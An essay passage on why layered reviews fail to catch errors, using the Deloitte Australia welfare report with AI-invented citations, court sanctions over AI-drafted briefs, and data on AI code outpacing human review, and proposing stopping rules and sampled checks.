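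Flow-by-Flow caps a score built from features that a clerk or a program can count. A patent application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 cited references would use up much more of the allowance than one with three claims and ten pages. People whose submissions exceed the cap can still submit them by another route, for instance after a waiting period tied to their identity. In simulations based on assumed figures, the scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. This advantage disappeared in most runs if the scheme's effect on load faded within about six years. Naito hasn't calibrated the model on a real institution and presents the scheme as a way to delay overload.

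The scoring system is meant for bodies that must accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and journals. A health authority can limit its agenda instead. Copying the score would also be risky because it counts pages and references, which gives people a reason to leave out evidence. A two-page memo with an untested guess would use less of the official's allowance than the same memo with the staffing records attached.

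### A stopping rule for the clinic memo

The authority could adopt the following rule for any decision that would be hard to reverse, before anyone drafts a paper under it.

| Part of the rule | For the clinic memo |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A claim that the recommendation depends on has no record behind it when the paper reaches the board's secretary |
| Who may halt | The secretary, the official's manager, any board member or the clinic's manager, each acting alone |
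| During the halt | The clinic stays open, and nobody gives notice to the landlord or the staff |
| What restarts the work | Someone other than the author finds a record that supports the claim, or the author removes the claim and justifies the recommendation without it |
| Time limit | After ten working days the board may meet anyway, but may not rely on the claim |
| Who may override | The chair and one other member together, but not the author or her manager |
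| Record of an override | The claim, the missing record, the reason for not waiting, both names, and a date for checking the outcome |

The secretary doesn't need to know anything about clinics to apply the trigger. She sees that the memo gives no source for "patients have moved to the new hospital" and takes it off Friday's agenda. Somebody has to get figures from the clinic or the hospital before the work can restart, and the clinic's schedule suggests that the missing doctor is the cause instead. The official then has to withdraw her explanation and might recommend that the authority hire a doctor.

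The time limit and the narrow trigger also protect the official. A board member who only dislikes the closure can't block it forever, because he has to name a claim that has no record, and the halt expires. The weakest part of the rule is the phrase "depends on", because an author might not list the claim about the hospital among her key claims, particularly if she no longer remembers that it was a guess. Anyone who can halt the paper should therefore also be able to add a claim to the list.

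The override needs a record for the same reason the prescribing alerts needed study. The written reason will get some attention if the chair overrides only one halt in a year. If she overrides nine out of ten, either the trigger is catching trivial gaps or she has stopped reading. The authority can find out which by checking what happened on the follow-up dates.

For an AI agent, the authority would have to build the halt into the software. Greenberg Traurig lists controls from the OCC's framework that would help, including narrow permissions, limits on how fast an agent can act, and kill switches. The simplest control is to block the agent from sending anything to the landlord until the secretary has released the paper.

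### Delay, pressure and emergencies

A halt is worth its cost when

*qH* > *D*,

where *q* is the chance that waiting will reveal a mistake and change the decision, *H* is the harm of going ahead wrongly, and *D* is the cost of the delay. If closing the clinic by mistake would do 50 times as much harm as two weeks' delay, the halt is justified whenever *q* exceeds 2%. If the memo had proposed shorter opening hours, which the authority could restore the next month, the harm might be only twice the cost of waiting, and *q* would have to exceed 50%. This is a reason to keep gates for decisions that are hard to undo. The OCC's framework likewise treats reversibility as a factor in how much control a system needs.

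The person who halts a decision takes most of the social risk. Everyone can see the delay, and if the missing record turns out to support the memo, she will look obstructive. If she lets a bad closure through, people may never find out. In the studies of power-imbalanced groups, junior members were reluctant to contradict their seniors even in an experiment. A mechanical trigger helps because the secretary only has to say that a record is missing, not that the official is wrong. The authority could also occasionally send her a paper with a planted gap. If she passes it, her manager should first ask whether somebody told her not to hold things up.

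In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than acting, as it did for the four patients who needed their drugs. The revised banking guidance sensibly allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before anyone has validated it. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Similarly, if the clinic's ceiling became unsafe, the manager could close the building that afternoon for two weeks, with a set reopening date, but the permanent decision would still have to pass the gate.

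If the lease came up for renewal on Friday, the official might argue that the board had no time to wait for the schedule. A deadline is not always an emergency, so the chair should first ask the landlord for another month. If he refused, she would have to compare the cost of renewing the lease if the clinic was not needed with the harm of losing the clinic if it was. The two people who signed the override would have to record that comparison and note that nobody yet knew why visits had fallen.

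## Why can a document pass several reviews and still be wrong?

Under that stopping rule, the official, her manager, the board's secretary and the board would each read the clinic memo. Each extra reader lowers the chance that an error survives, but often by much less than people expect. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte Australia delivered a government report that cited invented sources, even though its staff had reviewed the AI output and the client had gone through the draft's footnotes.

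### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract, worth about A$440,000, required Deloitte to compare the system's code with law and policy and recommend improvements.

Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, without telling the department. The team gave these tools its source list and draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in the right style. It also had them shorten a summary of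 a court case about a welfare debt. (Deloitte later disclosed a GPT-4o tool in the corrected report, according to NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*. Its letters indicate that this was the approved code tool, not the ones behind the errors.)

The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two non-existent books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. It also misspelled Justice Davies's name as "Davis" and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Several people had a chance to stop these errors.

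| When | Who could have caught the errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The department, when it approved AI tools | It approved a tool for code; Deloitte didn't tell it about the citations |
| After the AI edits | Deloitte's team, trained to compare AI output with sources | The team corrected some errors and missed others |
| 1 July 2025 | Department staff checking the draft's footnotes | They reported broken links and page-numbering problems |
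| On delivery | The department, before it paid the last instalment | It paid, and later asked for the money back |
| After publication | Any reader who knew the field | Chris Rudge, an outside academic, noticed an implausible book |
| 22 August | Deloitte, when it answered the first complaint | It said only the footnotes and reference list contained errors |
| September | Reviewers working under Deloitte's chief risk officer | They corrected the report, but it needed more corrections in February 2026 |

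The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released the email from 1 July. It lists twelve "formatting issues", nine of them about broken links. The email doesn't show whether the invented books were already in that draft, but their entries in the final report had no links, so checking links would not have exposed them.

Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem without following a procedure. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), he saw a book title far outside Crawford's field and knew at once that it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret".

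After the press became involved, the department's staff checked the footnotes one by one. Five footnotes gave the same wrong number for a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The staff flagged the mistake in three of them and marked the other two "Accurate". Their spreadsheet also had no column for whether a source supported the sentence that cited it.

### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte answered the first complaint on the day it arrived, writing that the errors "in no way impact or affect the substantive content of the report". Five days later, a journalist pointed out the invented quotation in the report's summary of the court case. Deloitte corrected the summary but maintained that its findings had not changed.

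The review's findings about the code may well still hold, since an invented book can't change how a computer system works. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* reports that the Ombudsman found agencies had cancelled payments unlawfully under the framework. That finding came from a separate investigation and gives some support to a critical review of the system.

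The parts of the report that rest on academic work are more doubtful. In one case, the AI probably garbled a real source. The report gave the wrong title for an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, but he had published one on a similar subject in the same journal issue. According to the complaint the department received, Carney argued in that article against the position Deloitte had cited it to support. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic".

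Other corrections are harder to explain as formatting slips. The report had cited six page ranges in one of the non-existent books attributed to Crawford, and Deloitte replaced all six with the same book chapter, without page numbers. Deloitte also replaced an invented article about social security with a real one by the same scholar about the office of the Information Commissioner. The team seems unlikely to have relied on these replacements when it wrote the original sentences. Rudge found that the corrected report replaced single false references with as many as eight new ones, and he also inferred that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. This doesn't show that the claims are false, since some may be common knowledge with many good sources.

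Deloitte could therefore be right that no finding changed, but it has not shown that evidence supports every finding. An author can remove a citation without changing her conclusion if the citation was only decorative. A better test would be to strike out the false sources behind each recommendation and ask someone outside the firm whether the remaining evidence is enough. Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review that the firm calls independent. The firm's statement is plausible for the code analysis but unproven for recommendations that depend on the academic literature.

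Deloitte also gave conflicting accounts of its checks. On 2 September, it told the Finance Department that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm needs a better process if staff followed the existing one, or a way to enforce the existing one if they didn't.

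Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, complained that Deloitte had never told her department that AI caused the errors. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the fee, and it did. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records another update after the correction, on 3 February 2026, but not what changed.

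Deloitte Canada faced similar complaints about a 526-page health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost nearly $1.6 million. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a local news outlet's investigation, which found that some of the health report's cost-effectiveness conclusions relied on made-up papers. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only for a small number of citations.

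### Why three reviews are not three times as safe

Suppose each of three reviewers catches 60% of the errors in a document. If their misses are unrelated, 6.4% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all three.

Some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose three reviewers check a document. Half of its errors are obvious, like a broken link, and every reviewer catches them. The other half look plausible, like a made-up book title, and each reviewer catches only 20% of those. Each reviewer catches 60% of all errors on average, but 0.5 × 0.8³, or 25.6%, get past all three.

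| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if all are equally hard to see | Errors missed if half are obvious and half fluent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 32% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% |

An organisation that knows only its reviewers' average can't tell which column it is in. For two reviewers of equal skill, if the chance *p* of catching an error varies from one error to the next, the share they both miss is

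(1 − *p̄*)² + Var(*p*),

where *p̄* is the average of *p* and Var(*p*) is its variance. Here both terms are 0.16, which gives the 32% in the table. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes a second reviewer less useful than the simple multiplication suggests.

The reviewers in the last column miss the same errors because those errors are hard for all of them, even though they don't copy one another and may never meet. Similarly, the two AI claim-checkers were often wrong about the same claims.

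Comparing reviewers' lists may not reveal that they missed errors. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. An office could estimate the number of errors in a document the same way. If two reviewers find six errors each and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 6 ÷ 5, or about seven. Together they have found seven different errors, so they would conclude that none remain. But a document with five obvious errors and five that read fluently could easily produce the same lists, and three of the fluent errors would still be in it.

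An organisation would need ten reviewers like these to bring the share of missed errors below 6.4%. It could reach 6.4% with only three if one of them caught 80% of the fluent errors, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064. Rudge was that kind of reader for Deloitte's report, and the receptionist would be one for the clinic memo.

### When everyone relies on someone else

The calculation also assumes that people review as carefully in a group as they would alone. If each of the three reviewers relies on the others and catches only 26% of errors instead of 60%, together they miss about 40%, the same as one careful reviewer working alone. This is true even when all errors are equally hard to catch.

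An Illinois court dealt with a lawyer's reliance on later reviewers in December 2025, in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes how a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief. She told the court she knew other partners, including lead counsel, would review her work. She relied on them to check it, but lead counsel said he did not regard checking cases as part of his final review.

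The firm's policy did little to prevent this. It had once required the IT department and the firm's leaders to approve any use of AI in a brief. By the time of the case, lawyers no longer needed that approval and only had to review the AI's output meticulously themselves.

Lead counsel argued that the brief contained one false citation among 58 cases. The other side then found 14 places where a cited case did not support what the brief said, along with material invented by AI in two earlier filings. The court penalized the firm $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000. It considered the lawyers' conduct most serious after they had had time to discover the full extent of the errors. In both this case and Deloitte's, the people who had missed the errors also made the first estimate of how many there were, and it was too low.

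In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026, the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

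The clerk had found invented quotations in the draft, so the tool could have invented others. The lawyer set out to correct only the errors the clerk had found, and he used the same tool to do it, much as the lawyer in *Flycatcher* relied on AI to review his brief. Corrections can introduce new errors, so a corrected draft should go back to the person who found the original ones.

An organisation can make reviewers less likely to rely on each other to catch errors by giving each one a different job and recording who has which. At the health authority, the secretary could check that every important claim has a record behind it, the manager could open the records, and the board could judge whether the recommendation follows. If the manager skipped his part, he couldn't say he had left it to the others. The three would also be less likely to miss the same errors than if they all read the whole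 memo looking for anything odd.

### More drafts than hours to check them

Dividing review work well does not give reviewers more time to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

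Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

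The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number without any human review therefore rose from 11 to about 99, although the number with human comments also rose, from 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

This loss of human attention did not visibly lower quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the fear that reducing human review quickly lets in a lot of bad code. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or many of the earlier human reviews had caught little.

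He et al. studied one company with unusually generous AI budgets. They caution that reversals don't capture all defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain, and that the company may have labelled mainly safer changes as AI-written. Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can reverse the change. Users can often see when software fails, but if the authority closed the clinic for the wrong reason, there would be no similar failure to reveal the mistake.

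AI-assisted work in public code projects also often gets little review, though the pattern is uneven. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people and AI together in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive users may account for much of the gap.

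AI-written work can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In Naito's terms, the number of documents and the time each one needs may both be growing, so counting documents alone would understate the shortage of reviewers.

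### Choosing what to check

He and colleagues advise companies to plan their review capacity and decide in advance which changes can skip human review, but they leave open how to divide up scarce attention. One simple approach is to rank papers by the harm that an hour of checking would prevent,

*qdH* / *t*,

where *q* is the chance that a paper contains a serious error, *d* is the chance that a check catches it, *H* is the harm it would do, and *t* is the time the check takes.

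In this invented example, the official's manager has ten hours a month. One paper in ten contains a serious error, and a proper check catches half of those errors. The units of harm are arbitrary.

| Type of paper | Papers a month | Hours to check one | Harm from a serious error | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a service | 2 | 3 | 500 | 8.3 |
| Changing staff levels | 8 | 1 | 40 | 2.0 |
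| Routine purchases | 30 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |

He would need 29 hours to check everything. If he spends ten hours checking about a third of each type, he prevents an average of 24 units of harm a month. If he spends those ten hours checking both closures first and then four of the staffing papers, he prevents 58 units.

Under a strict ranking, the manager would never check the purchases, and their authors would soon realise it. He would also never learn whether his guess of one error in ten was right. He can avoid both problems by spending one of his ten hours on two randomly chosen purchases, which lowers the harm he prevents only from 58 to about 56. Over a year he would check 24 purchases and, if his guess is right, have about a 71% chance of catching at least one serious error. If he caught none, he couldn't assume that purchases were safe.

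Random checks also work within a document. The department listed 141 footnotes in Deloitte's report, and at least 11 of them cited one of the four false references identified in the first complaint. If the department had picked 20 footnotes at random and looked up each source before paying, it would have had about an 83% chance of finding at least one of those 11. Under a rule that any invented source sends the whole document back, finding one would have been enough to return the report.

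Sampling is much less likely to catch a single decisive error. If the clinic memo contained 40 claims and the manager checked ten at random, he would have a one-in-four chance of checking the claim about the hospital. He should use sampling only for claims that the recommendation doesn't depend on.
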